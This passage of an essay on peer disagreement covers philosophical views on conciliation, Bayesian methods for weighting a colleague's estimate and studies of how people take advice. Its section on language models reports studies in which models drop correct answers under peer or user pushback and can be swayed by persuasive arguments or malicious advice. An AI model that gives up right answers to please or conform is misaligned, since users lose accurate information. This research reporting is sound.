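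This reply raises a puzzle that Christensen credits to Kelly. Once the two people have met, they have the same evidence and the same credence of 0.5, so it is hard to see how 0.5 could be reasonable for one and not for the other. Christensen answers that the force of the evidence depends on whom it is about. A bystander who reads the evidence correctly and hears both opinions should finish below 0.5, because one opinion supports her reading and the other counts against it. The person who began at 0.2 can't use her own opinion to check itself, so she has only the dissent to consider and should move further than the bystander.

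Philosophers disagree about whether two people who can't tell which of them reasoned well should nevertheless respond differently. Kelly thinks they should, because people who reason well have at least some awareness that they did. His view is attractive as a standard for judging people once someone has found the mistake, but it is hard to use as advice because each person will think the other made it.

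The restaurant case is also a problem for Kelly's view. He accepts that the friends should suspend judgment. According to *Begging the Question Against a Peer?* (Kotilainen, 2021), he explains this by saying that the case contains no substantial evidence apart from the disagreement itself. But a correct sum is a short proof that the share is $43, and Kelly thinks there may be no stronger evidence than a correctly recognised proof. If the sum hardly counts as evidence, that must be because people often make mistakes in mental arithmetic, and you can give weight to that fact only by setting the sum aside. Chaturvedi and Kashyap conclude that any defensible total evidence view needs something like Independence too.

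Jennifer Lackey, who holds a justificationist view, argues instead that you may stand firm if your belief was very strongly justified before the disagreement and you have what she calls personal information, things you know about yourself but can't know about your peer. Suppose you are the diner who checked $43 on paper and with a calculator, and your friend, who seems to have been just as careful, reports $45. Most people think you should hardly lower your confidence. You know that you were paying attention, haven't taken any drugs and aren't joking, but you can't be nearly as sure of these things about your friend.

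Suppose you and a friend get different answers to a sum, and you know that you aren't joking or drugged. If you did the sum in your head, this knowledge barely supports your answer over your friend's, because an ordinary slip is much more likely than a joke or a drug. It helps more after careful checking, because strange explanations are then more likely than a slip, and you can rule out more of them for yourself than for your friend.

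Lackey takes this case to refute Independence, since your great confidence in $43 seems to be what counts against your friend. Christensen accepts her verdict on the case but not her conclusion. Before seeing the bill, you could have worked out that two people who check their answers so thoroughly will almost never disagree, and that if they did, something odd would probably have happened to the one you know less about. This reasoning does not rely on the figure of $43.

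### Absurd answers and moral disputes

The restaurant case separates the right-reasons view from the other views but does little to show how those views differ from one another. Two more cases help show the differences. In one, your friend says each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill. In the other, two friends disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible.

| | $43 against $45, from mental sums | $43 against $450 | A dispute about abortion |
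|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | Be about equally confident in both answers | Keep your answer | Move only if you count the other person as a peer on such questions |
| Right reasons | Keep your answer if you did the sum correctly | Keep your answer | Keep your view if you judged the arguments correctly |
| Total evidence | Suspend judgment | Keep your answer | Consider the arguments as well as who disagrees |
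| Justificationist | Move substantially | Keep your answer | Move unless your view had very strong justification |

Nobody thinks you should take your friend's answer of $450 seriously, but explanations differ. Kelly's is the simplest. You know the total, and a share can't exceed it, so your evidence far outweighs your friend's opinion. Elga can't use this explanation, because it relies on reasoning about the bill. He asks instead what you would have expected beforehand. You would probably have thought that if your friend gave an answer that seemed insane to you, your friend would be the one who was wrong. But if your friend finds your answer equally insane, and each of you has been right in half of such disputes, Elga accepts that you should be no more confident in your answer than in your friend's.

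This seems right for two people with that strange history. But the explanation depends on how an answer strikes you, and that is close to the reasoning that Independence excludes. Bogardus (2009) supports the equal weight view but rejects both Elga's and Christensen's accounts of such cases. He relies instead on a distinction between knowing something from reports and being directly acquainted with it.

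Elga's example of a moral dispute involves Ann and Beth, who stand at opposite ends of the political spectrum. They disagree about abortion, whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how much rights matter in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of the questions related to abortion. Even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion itself, she won't expect Beth to be right about it, so she doesn't regard Beth as a peer on the subject and needn't move her confidence halfway toward Beth's.

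Christensen doubts that Ann can dismiss Beth's opinion so easily, because Ann also knows that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments. Moreover, if Beth was Ann's peer when they first disagreed about souls, Ann should have become less sure of her own view, so she can't count that disagreement as one of Beth's mistakes. She can build up a list of Beth's errors only by staying confident in her own view each time they disagree.

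Steadfast philosophers can say that some moral beliefs don't need this kind of defence. Michael Bergmann holds that he has a genuine insight that torturing young children to death is wrong, and that he can report this insight to a moral nihilist but can't pass it on. Kotilainen explains that such arguments depend on the view that reasons you can't share may still justify your belief. Ernest Sosa holds a view of this kind, and observes that people can rarely say why they are sure of an old maths teacher's name. But abortion is unlike both torture and sums checked with a calculator. Christensen notes that beliefs that deserve extreme confidence are almost never disputed, so whatever lets people keep those beliefs will seldom help them in a real controversy.

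### Deciding that the other person was never a peer

Ann's treatment of Beth is an example of peer demotion, in which someone treats disagreement itself as evidence that the other person is less reliable than she seemed. This is sometimes reasonable, though it can look like a way of avoiding conciliation altogether. Christensen, adapting an example of Kelly's, imagines a meteorology student who meets a stranger in a seminar. They disagree about one claim, and the student becomes less confident in it. They then disagree about two dozen more, most of them unrelated. By then the student should suspect that something is badly wrong with the stranger's judgment, and become confident again about the first claim.

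Christensen shows how this can happen without breaking Independence by using almanacs in place of people. Suppose that 99 percent of almanacs are right 98 percent of the time, while the other 1 percent, from a careless publisher, are right only 1 percent of the time. You have excellent reason to think that yours is a good one, but you know nothing about the stranger's. The chance that the stranger's almanac is wrong about a given claim is

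$$0.99 \times 0.02 + 0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.0297$$

Suppose that the two almanacs disagree about whether some claim is true, and that their errors are unrelated. The probability that yours is right is then

$$\frac{0.98 \times 0.0297}{0.98 \times 0.0297 + 0.02 \times 0.9703} \approx 0.60$$

Your confidence should therefore fall from 98 percent to 60 percent. If the almanacs also disagree about a second, unrelated claim, your confidence in the first should climb back to 93 percent, and after a third disagreement it should exceed 99 percent. Two good almanacs will rarely disagree three times in a row, so the stranger almost certainly has a bad one.

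This reasoning isn't circular, because it uses only the number of disagreements and not the content of either almanac. But it works only because you had a separate reason to trust your own. If you had given your almanac the same 1 percent chance of being bad, you could conclude from the disagreements that one of the two was probably worthless, but not which one. People who consider themselves unusually free of bias may think they have such a reason when they don't.

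The disagreements also have to be unrelated. The engineer and her colleague might get different loads for all 20 beams in the building, and she might conclude that he can't add. But if she left out the cladding every time, all 20 discrepancies come from one disagreement about whether the beams carry it, and the last 19 add almost no evidence beyond the first.

David Enoch thinks you may trust a peer less with no reason beyond the disagreement itself. His argument, as Justin reports it, is that you can only reason from your own beliefs. When a peer denies something you believe, you therefore think she has got a fact wrong, rather than comparing two opinions from the outside. Enoch thinks you should become less confident in the belief, trust yourself less, and reduce your trust in the peer even more. He accepts that this allows some bootstrapping, but thinks the alternative is scepticism.

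Justin objects that Enoch counts the disagreement twice, once as a sign that you may be wrong and once as the peer's mistake. The almanac example suggests that this objection is too hasty, because one piece of evidence can count against both people. In that example, a single disagreement lowers your confidence in your own answer from 98 to 60 percent and raises the chance that the stranger's almanac is a bad one from 1 to 20 percent. But Enoch lacks a reason, apart from the dispute itself, for lowering your trust in the peer more than your trust in yourself.

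### The threat of scepticism

Many people who are as clever and well informed as you reject your views on politics, religion and ethics. If they are all your peers, the equal weight view seems to require you to suspend judgment on almost everything controversial. Elga calls this the problem of spinelessness. Richard Feldman, another conciliationist, thinks that two equally careful people who disagree about the same evidence should suspend judgment.

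Elga replies that peers are rarer than they seem. On contested questions, people tend to count as peers those who already share most of their views, as the case of Ann and Beth illustrates, so disagreement will seldom require them to give way. This makes the equal weight view easier to follow, but the engineer would get little protection from a rule that let her discount everyone who disagreed with her about how buildings carry their loads, since the colleagues who remained would be those most likely to share her mistakes.

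Christensen considers a more extreme threat. A man in an aluminium foil hat tells you that most people are deluded, that only people who wear such hats can think straight, and that he learned this from Elvis, whose face appeared in his waffle. He disputes nearly everything you believe, including your belief that you are sane. If Independence forbids you to use any belief he disputes, you have almost nothing left to judge him by.

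Christensen prefers a rule on which you move towards another person's view only so far as you have independent reason to think that they are about as well informed as you and as likely to have reasoned correctly. Your friend's record at splitting bills gives you plenty of reason to think so, but you have almost none for the man in the hat. Under this rule, the pressure to revise shrinks gradually as two people have less common ground. If you instead had to move towards anyone you couldn't independently show to be less reliable than you, you would have to move towards the man in the hat, because you couldn't show anything about him on grounds he would accept.

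Kelly adds that the number of dissenters is often misleading, because their opinions depend on one another. The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that people of his generation who studied at Oxford mostly accepted a distinction between two kinds of truth that those who studied at Harvard mostly rejected. The split would have been a much better reason for doubt if they had all made up their minds separately.

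These replies limit the scepticism but don't remove it. On some open questions, specialists with equally good records independently reach opposite conclusions, and conciliationists have to accept that neither side should be confident. This seems to count in favour of conciliationism. If half of the equally able engineers in an office got 460 kilonewtons and half got 510, nobody should order steel based on either figure.

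### Whether conciliationism is finished

Weatherson points out that many capable philosophers reject the equal weight view, so a conciliationist who treats them as peers should apparently become much less confident in it. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, accepts that a fully conciliatory view can give incoherent advice when the dispute is about disagreement itself, and concludes that no such view can be right. He proposes instead that people move toward their peers' views on many other subjects, but not on how to respond to disagreement. This removes the incoherence, though a critic may find the exception ad hoc.

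Steadfast philosophers can consistently keep their view when others dispute it. In *The epistemic significance of disagreement*, an earlier and more steadfast essay, Kelly considers the many people who reject his thesis that disagreement is no good reason for scepticism. He admits that he finds their disagreement somewhat unsettling, but thinks he wouldn't if he were more rational. His position is consistent, but a stubborn person's mistaken opinion of himself can be consistent too.

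Critics have written an "obituary" for conciliationism, and in 2024 Dixon declared there was "no hope" for it. He argues that if peers should suspend judgment about any claim they disagree on, they should suspend judgment about conciliationism, because they disagree about that too. Any defence of it will rest on premises that some peers also dispute, so conciliationists can't rely on the defence either.

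Justin replies that Dixon treats belief as all or nothing. If people hold beliefs with different degrees of confidence, a disagreement may lower their confidence without forcing them to suspend judgment. For example, if nine peers have a credence of 0.8 in conciliationism and one has a credence of 0.1, moving to the average would leave them all at 0.73, and they could still reasonably favour it. So conciliationism need not defeat itself. But Justin also says that conciliationism has received "largely negative attention", and if most philosophers who have studied it reject it, the average might be well below one half. Even then, the objection would show only that its supporters shouldn't be confident of it, not that it is false.

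Justin's other main task is to defend Independence against an objection from Kelly's later work. In Kelly's example, Rory mentions the Black Death to Max, a fellow editor, who replies that it never happened. She has always thought that he knew as much history as she did, and he doesn't seem drunk or tired. Still, it seems absurd for her to doubt that the plague took place, and her obvious reason for dismissing Max is her overwhelming evidence that it did. Kelly concludes that begging the question against a peer isn't always a mistake.

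Christensen answers such cases by saying that Max is probably joking or unwell. Justin proposes that Independence excludes only the reasoning that the disagreement puts in question. Rory can't appeal to common historical knowledge, because she and Max are peers about that, but she can use what she read in a long article about the plague. This makes the principle more precise but seems to get the right result for the wrong reason, since someone who had never read the article would surely also be right to keep believing in the Black Death.

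Justin claims only that if evidence about how well people have reasoned should change their beliefs about the subject they were reasoning about, then conciliationism probably follows. He leaves open whether such evidence should change those beliefs.

### Whether peers owe one another revision

If the engineer should become less confident, it might be because her colleague's figure is evidence of a mistake, or because she owes it to him as an equal. The philosopher Fabienne Peter has argued that peers who deliberate together are accountable to one another. On her account, a peer's claim gives you a reason to revise your belief in something like the way that a person's demand that you get off their foot gives you a reason to move. A doctor who advises you to stop smoking gives you a different kind of reason, one based on the medical facts rather than on the doctor's standing to make demands.

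Chaturvedi and Kashyap think peers are more like the doctor. They ask what you should do if you learn that an equally reliable person, now dead, once studied your question and reached the opposite answer, without knowing you were working on it. You should still become less confident, even though the dead can't demand anything of you.

They also compare two cases about a logician called Gargi, who is 90 percent confident that a conclusion follows from some premises. In one, she learns that an equally good logician is only 10 percent confident. In the other, she learns that she has taken a drug under which only half her answers are right, however sure she feels. They argue that in both cases she should drop to 50 percent because she has learned something about how reliable her answer is. Since nobody demands anything of her in the drug case, a demand isn't needed to explain why she should lower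 her confidence when another logician disagrees.

People who take part in a shared inquiry, such as co-authors or scientists in the same field, may owe one another a hearing and an answer to their objections. An engineer, for example, may owe her colleague an explanation of why she left out a load that he included. But she doesn't owe it to him as a courtesy to lower her confidence, and if she finds that he made a mistake, she can return to her original confidence without wronging him.

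### Where the advice differs

All sides agree that the right response depends on what you have reason to think about the other person's information, skill and state of mind, so they agree about how to treat peers known to be unreliable. Elga gives the example of a friend who can't think straight in hot weather. If you were 80 percent confident beforehand that she would be the mistaken one in any disagreement on a hot day, you should be 80 percent confident of it when one occurs. A steadfast philosopher would accept this, because your reason for discounting her is independent of the question in dispute. If someone is wrong more often than right on yes-or-no questions, as the bad almanacs are, his disagreement should make you more confident.

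The main views also mostly agree about what to do when many peers disagree with you. If 99 people you consider your equals at arithmetic independently get the same answer and you get another, Elga would say you should accept theirs, and on Kelly's view so many independent opinions would usually outweigh your own reasoning. You could ignore them all only on the right-reasons view, and only if your sum was correct.

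The advice differs most when one peer disagrees with you, you both have plenty of evidence, and nothing independent of the dispute favours either of you. On the equal weight view, you should think you are as likely to be wrong as your peer. On Kelly's view, you may keep more of your confidence if you judged the evidence well. On Lackey's, you may do so if your belief was very strongly justified to begin with. If you can't tell whether you meet either condition, it would be unwise to assume you do.

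The choice between these views makes little difference for the engineer. Her calculation involved many judgments about what to include, and engineers leave things out often enough that an ordinary omission could easily explain a gap of 50 kilonewtons. Her justification was therefore not the kind that would let her remain confident on Lackey's view. She could not remain confident on Kelly's view either, because the drawings show the cladding, so her evidence never supported 460 kilonewtons. She should have doubted the figure before her colleague said anything.

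## Calculating how far to move

If the engineer accepts that a disagreement should make her less confident, she still has to decide how much less. If her colleague only approves or rejects her sheet, she needs to know how often he objects to wrong calculations and how often to correct ones. If he gives a figure of his own, she needs to know how large his errors usually are compared with hers.

### Updating a yes-or-no belief

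The engineer starts out 80 percent confident that her calculation is right. If that confidence is justified, then out of 100 calculations she is equally confident about, 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

Suppose a researcher gets 80 of every 100 calculations right, and an honest colleague who works separately objects to 80 percent of her wrong calculations and 20 percent of her right ones. (These numbers are imaginary.) He will object to 16 wrong calculations and 16 right ones, so after an objection she should be 50 percent confident that her calculation is right. He will approve 4 wrong ones and 64 right ones, so after an approval she should be 94 percent confident.

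She can get the same answers by multiplying the odds that she is wrong by the likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{feedback})}{P(\text{right} \mid \text{feedback})} = \frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

Her starting odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The honest colleague's objection has a ratio of 0.80/0.20, or 4, which raises her odds to even. His approval has a ratio of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25, which lowers her starting odds to 1 to 16.

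| Colleague | Objects to wrong calculations | Objects to right calculations | Her confidence after an objection | Her confidence after an approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, works separately | 80% | 20% | 50% | 94% |
| Rival who gains by objecting | 95% | 80% | 77% | 94% |
| Honest, but shares her flaws | 30% | 5% | 40% | 84% |

She learns little from the rival's objection, because he objects to 83 of the 100 calculations and 64 of those are right. But his approval is as good as the honest colleague's, since only one of the 17 calculations he approves is wrong. The colleague who shares her flaws objects to only 10 calculations, and 6 of them are wrong, so she should take his objection very seriously. But he also approves 14 of the 20 wrong calculations, so his approval should hardly reassure her.

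The rival's rates depend on what he stands to gain. If he would rather keep quiet about the cladding until she has ordered the steel, he will approve wrong calculations too, and his approval will be much weaker evidence that hers are right.

If two colleagues respond and their errors are unrelated, she can multiply her odds by both ratios. Suppose the honest colleague approves and the rival objects. Her odds of being wrong become 0.25 × 0.25 × 1.19, or 0.074, which leaves her 93 percent confident, one percentage point lower than without the rival's objection.

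She can check whether she is doing this properly by averaging her confidence across the possible outcomes. The honest colleague leaves her at 50 percent in 32 cases out of 100 and at 94 percent in the other 68, which averages to the 80 percent she began with. If she could expect feedback to raise her confidence on average, she should have been more confident before asking. An agent whose confidence goes up on average is giving approvals too much weight or objections too little.

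Even 94 percent may not be enough. It means that one in 17 approved calculations is wrong, which is far too many for beams.

### Combining two estimates

When the colleague answers "510", the engineer can move part of the way from 460 towards his figure. The best fraction depends on her error spread $s_1$ (the standard deviation of her errors, or roughly their typical size), his error spread $s_2$, and the correlation $r$ between their errors. We assume for now that neither person's estimates tend to be too high or too low.

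If she moves a fraction $w$ of the distance, her new error is $(1-w)$ times her old error plus $w$ times his. The variance of that mixture is

$$V = (1-w)^2 s_1^2 + w^2 s_2^2 + 2w(1-w)\,r\,s_1 s_2$$

The last term is the part that comes from errors they share. To find the $w$ that makes $V$ smallest, set its slope to zero:

$$-(1-w)s_1^2 + w s_2^2 + (1-2w)\,r\,s_1 s_2 = 0$$

Collecting the terms in $w$ gives

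$$w = \frac{s_1^2 - r s_1 s_2}{s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2 r s_1 s_2}$$

Suppose her error spread is 10 kilonewtons and his is 15.

| Error correlation | Best weight on his figure | New estimate | Error spread at the best weight | Error spread if she simply averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 475 | 8.3 | 9.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 467 | 9.8 | 10.9 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 460 | 10.0 | 11.5 |

At a correlation of 2/3, his error behaves like her error with some unrelated noise added, so his figure gives her no useful information. At higher correlations, the formula gives his figure a negative weight, so she should move away from it. This can make sense if he makes the same mistakes as she does but larger, but she would have to know the correlation very precisely, so treating a negative weight as zero is safer.

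If the two are equally accurate, the best weight is one half at any correlation below 1, as a conciliationist would expect. The correlation affects only how much she gains by averaging. If both have a spread of 10, averaging reduces it to 7.1 when their errors are unrelated, to 8.7 at a correlation of 0.5 and to 9.7 at 0.9.

She may also be unsure of his bias. Suppose she knows that he tends to estimate too high, by anything from 0 to 60 kilonewtons, with every amount equally likely. She can subtract 30, which turns his 510 into 480, but the true bias may be up to 30 more or less than that. A quantity spread evenly over a range of 60 has a variance of 60²/12, or 300. If the bias has nothing to do with their other errors, she adds this to $s_2^2$ in the formula, which goes from 225 to 525. With no correlation, his weight falls from 0.31 to 0.16, and she moves only to 463. (If their errors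 are correlated, she should leave $s_2$ unchanged in the terms containing $r$.)

A large but steady bias does much less harm. If she subtracts 30 from the estimates of the colleague whose last four were 28, 30, 31 and 31 too high, the remaining errors have a spread of only about 1.4. If four estimates were enough to go on, she could give his corrected figure a weight of 0.98.

She can easily get her own spread wrong too. Her three passes came to 463, 458 and 459, which suggests a spread of about 2. If she used that in the formula and assumed no correlation, she would give her colleague a weight of 0.02 and move by one kilonewton. But that spread doesn't reflect the missing cladding, so she should estimate $s_1$ by comparing her past calculations with loads measured on site. Uncertainty about her own bias adds to $s_1^2$, as uncertainty about his adds to $s_2^2$, and it increases the weight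 she should give him. Because of the bias blind spot, she will probably add only the uncertainty about his bias.

The size of the disagreement is also informative. With spreads of 10 and 15 and unrelated errors, the difference between their figures should have a standard deviation of about 18. If the errors follow a bell curve, a gap of at least 50 would occur less than once in 100 comparisons. There is probably an error that neither spread accounts for, and she would do better to look for it than to settle on 475.

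### How far people move

Psychologists measure the same fraction, $w$, in experiments. Someone makes an estimate, sees an adviser's and gives a final answer. The weight of advice is

$$\frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32 percent of the way towards the advice of advisers described as low in quality, 37 percent for those described neutrally and 48 percent for those described as high in quality. The first two figures did not differ significantly. All three may be somewhat too high, because these experiments usually count a move away from the advice as no move.

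Whether 37 percent is too little depends on the adviser. If the two people's errors are unrelated, the formula gives 37 percent as the right weight for an adviser whose error spread is 1.3 times one's own. The right weight is 50 percent for an adviser with the same spread and 80 percent for an expert with half the spread, so people probably lose most by underusing good advisers.

The loss also depends on how much people vary around the average move. Suppose two people are equally accurate, and their errors are unrelated and have a spread of 10. Someone who always moved 37 percent of the way toward the other's estimate would reduce the spread to 7.3, hardly worse than the 7.1 from moving halfway. Someone who ignored the other person half the time and moved 74 percent of the way the rest of the time would also average 37 percent, but would have a spread of 9.0. Real people may be closer to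 the second pattern, since those who knew the food in the calorie experiment described earlier kept their first estimate about half the time.

In *Naïve realism and capturing the "wisdom of dyads"*, Liberman, Minson and colleagues studied pairs of equals. They asked 82 people ten political questions, such as whether to remove "under God" from the US Pledge of Allegiance, and had them estimate how many others in the participant pool had said yes. After seeing a partner's views and estimates, people moved their own estimates 28.6 percent of the way towards the partner's. They rated their own estimates as more objective than their partner's, and the larger the gap between these ratings, the less they moved. People who had to rate both estimates for bias before revising gave their partner's more weight than people who rated them afterwards.

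A second study, of 130 Israeli business students, measured accuracy. Their first estimates missed by 18.4 percentage points on average. Seeing a partner's estimate reduced the error to 16.8, while averaging the two estimates would have reduced it to about 15.9. The pairs then had to agree on a joint estimate, which missed by 15.6. When they could answer separately again, they missed by 15.9, so they kept most of the benefit. Every pair went through the stages in the same order, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the questions for longer. In both studies, people gave less weight to partners who disagreed with them about the political issue itself, although those partners may have been the most likely to know something different.

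### Whether discounting is a mistake

People in these experiments would have been more accurate if they had listened more to advice. Jaquiery argues in *Context of advice* that egocentric discounting is still a sensible habit, because outside the laboratory advice can go wrong in ways that one's own opinion can't. In his examples, Sally asks her co-worker Hanan for advice. Hanan may discourage Sally from applying for a promotion because she wants the job herself. When Sally asks where to go on holiday, Hanan may mean well but give it much less thought than Sally has. And if Hanan says everything confidently, Sally may mistake her usual manner for certainty. Someone who has learned to expect these problems would keep discounting advice even in an experiment with honest advisers.

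A small suspicion of bias is enough to justify the discounting that Bailey and colleagues found. If two people's errors are unrelated and each has a standard deviation of 10, the best weight for each to give the other's estimate is 50 percent. If the other person may also have a bias of unknown size, with a standard deviation of 8.4, the best weight falls to 37 percent.

People also adjust how far they move according to what they are told about an adviser. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, another chapter of Jaquiery's work, reports an experiment in which 17 people guessed dates with help from two advisers. Participants read that one would give the best advice it could and that the other might sometimes mislead them, though a computer generated both advisers' suggestions in the same way. When they judged the advice honest, they moved 67 percent of the way towards the first adviser's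 suggestions and 48 percent towards the second's. The sample is tiny, but an earlier experiment with the same design gave the same result. Even 67 percent was probably too little. Participants' first guesses missed by about 19 years and the advice by about 8, so if those errors were unrelated, it would have been best to move roughly 85 percent of the way.

In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) removed most of the reasons to distrust an adviser. They had 89 people judge which way dots were moving, with advice from seven artificial agents that had no stake in the answer. People still gave their own judgments too much weight, even when told how accurate they and the adviser were, and this hurt them most with the best advisers. Jaquiery can reply that an old habit persists where it no longer helps, but this makes his account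 hard to test, because it then fits discounting in both dangerous and safe settings.

His defence also doesn't cover the studies he describes in which people gave several advisers about as much weight in total as they gave one. He concedes that this is far harder to justify. If four advisers are each as reliable as the person they advise, and their errors are unrelated, they should get 80 percent of the weight between them. Suspicion could explain why people treat them as one adviser only if the four might all be lying together or relying on the same source.

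The risk that the engineer's colleague is careless or hostile is a good reason for her to give his figure less weight, but she should count that risk only once. If she has already added it to $s_2^2$, she shouldn't discount his figure again just because it isn't hers.

### What language models do when contradicted

Language models can make the opposite mistake and move too far. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, which of two latitudes was correct for a city. They then told it that another model, with a stated accuracy, had chosen the same latitude or the other one. The other model didn't exist, but its stated accuracy let them calculate how far Gemma's confidence should have moved. When Gemma couldn't see its own first answer, disagreement moved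 its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, and agreement moved it 1.1 times as far.

Suppose a model is 80 percent confident and an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time disagrees. The model's confidence should fall to 63 percent, so it should keep its answer. When an adviser this accurate disagreed, Gemma usually switched unless its confidence was above about 96 percent. Even when the adviser was right only half the time, no better than chance, Gemma usually switched if its confidence was below 77 percent.

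Gemma also tended to keep its first answer when that answer was visible. When contradicted, it changed its answer 85 percent of the time if the first answer was hidden, but only 39 percent of the time if it was shown. Hiding the answer therefore removes this tendency but leaves nothing to offset the overreaction to contradiction. GPT-4o showed both tendencies too, though all the models in the study are now old.

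Moving too far does more harm when models also give up right answers. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) gave four small models the answers of six simulated peers. The models abandoned 15.6 percent of their right answers when the peers were split and 62.9 percent when all six gave the same wrong answer. Unanimous correct peers had a smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that the models corrected from 32.7 to 51.5 percent.

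Part of that difference comes from the design. Among the split peers, three gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. The right answer already had the most support, so changing to six wrong peers was a bigger shift than changing to six right ones. The questions that models first got wrong were also probably harder. The averages also combine models that behaved very differently. Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 95.5 percent of its right answers when all the peers were wrong and accepted 98.2 percent of the corrections when they were all right. Gemma-2-9B abandoned 18.4 percent and accepted 5.0 percent. Neither was very good at telling when the group was right, since Qwen followed it almost every time and Gemma mostly ignored it.

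Larger models seem to respond better to pushback. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) compared eight models from two families. When a user pushed back, the smallest models gave up right answers at three to five times the rate at which they corrected wrong ones, but the two rates were about equal in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Pushback can still lower accuracy when the rates are equal. If 80 of 100 answers are right and both rates are 20 percent, the model gives up 16 right answers and corrects 4 wrong ones.

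Telling a model to stand firm doesn't solve the problem. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open models. When four peers agreed on a wrong answer, the models abandoned 22.8 percent of their right answers to broad multiple-choice questions and 71.0 percent of their right answers to factual recall questions. These figures don't by themselves show that the models were unreasonable, because four peers who agree are often good evidence when nobody has scripted them to be wrong. But five prompts that asked for an immediate answer and were meant to reduce conformity each reduced one kind of error while increasing another. The strongest published prompt made the models keep 7.9 percentage points more of their right answers but accept 15.3 points fewer of the useful corrections.

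Such a prompt changes the weight a model gives to all its peers, good and bad. Asking models to work through the question before answering was the exception. On subjects where they could derive the answer, they kept 7.2 points more of their right answers and accepted 9.6 points more of the corrections. On hard science questions and factual recall, reasoning improved one of these but worsened the other, as the prompts had.

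A model can reasonably yield more when it is less likely to be right. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), each model conformed most on the tasks that were hardest for other models. The six models that reliably solved the tasks conformed 10.4 percent of the time. In 1951, the psychologist Solomon Asch found that people conformed 32 percent of the time when a group unanimously gave wrong answers.

A reason can also mislead a model that doesn't check it. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had models write arguments for wrong answers, then showed the arguments to models that had just answered correctly. Seven models abandoned between 17.5 and 97.3 percent of their correct answers, and GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4 percent. The researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning, which may have made them easier to persuade.

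Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, looked at what newer commercial models did before changing an answer. On arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often responded to a challenge by recalculating. After a user mildly questioned its answer, it gave up wrong answers 65 percentage points more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answers without showing new working. When a user expressed the opposite opinion, it gave up right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones. A count of changed answers would not distinguish the two models' changes, although only Sonnet's were good evidence of an error.

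Models can sometimes judge advice well but don't do so unless asked. In *Under the Influence* (2026), models rated the value of following a piece of advice from −1 to 1. They gave malicious advice −0.47 on average and helpful advice 0.54, yet malicious advice could still sway them when nobody had asked for a rating. People in Liberman's first study also made better use of a partner's estimate when they had to assess it before revising their own. Both models and people could therefore write down the value of a piece of feedback before deciding how much to change their beliefs.

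### When the rates are unknown

The engineer will seldom know exactly how often a colleague objects to wrong calculations, but she can start a record of the sheets he has reviewed, what he said about each and what turned out to be true. The record has to include the sheets he approved, because people tend to remember the objections that proved right. It will also be short, so it will give only a rough estimate. If he objected to 8 of 10 wrong sheets, his true rate could be anything from about half to well over 90 percent.

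She can therefore work with ranges. Suppose she thinks that he objects to between 60 and 90 percent of wrong calculations and to between 10 and 30 percent of right ones. If she starts out 80 percent confident, an objection should leave her between 31 and 67 percent confident, and an approval between 88 and 97 percent. If she will order steel only when she is 99 percent sure, she needs another check whatever he says, and more precise rates wouldn't change that.

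If she doesn't know what kind of colleague she is dealing with, she should average the objection rates, not the final confidences. Suppose he is equally likely to be the honest colleague or the rival in the table. The average rates are then 87.5 percent for wrong calculations and 50 percent for right ones. An objection is therefore 1.75 times as likely if her calculation is wrong, and it leaves her 70 percent confident. Averaging the final confidences of 50 and 77 percent would have given her 64 percent. The correct figure is higher because the rival objects much more often, so an objection raises the chance that the colleague is the rival from 50 to 72 percent.

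She could use this calculation as an excuse to dismiss every critic, so she should set the rates and the chance of rivalry before she hears what he thinks. She also shouldn't treat his title as a substitute for his record. When Qu and colleagues labelled one peer in a divided group as a team leader or something similar, the models abandoned more of their right answers and corrected slightly fewer of their wrong ones.

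When two people seem about equally good at estimating something, a plain average of their figures is a reasonable default. If their errors are unrelated, the average is better than the engineer's own figure unless the spread of her colleague's errors is more than 1.7 times hers. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit falls to 1.3 times. If she suspects he is worse than that, she can move a third of the way or less toward his figure.

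Checking her colleague's reasons can make these guesses unnecessary. The engineer would settle on 475 kilonewtons with a weight of 0.31, or 485 by averaging. The true load is 500, so the best weight would have been 0.8, but she could not have worked that out from either person's record. When they compare their sheets line by line, they find that he included 40 for cladding, which she left out, and allowed 10 more than she did for the floor finish. The drawings show that the beam does carry the cladding and that her figure for the finish is right. She adds 40, he subtracts 10, and both get 500.

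They reached that agreement by correcting each other, so it doesn't count as two independent opinions, and they may still both have missed something. Before she orders the steel, she should give the drawings to someone who has seen neither sheet and ask what load the beam carries.
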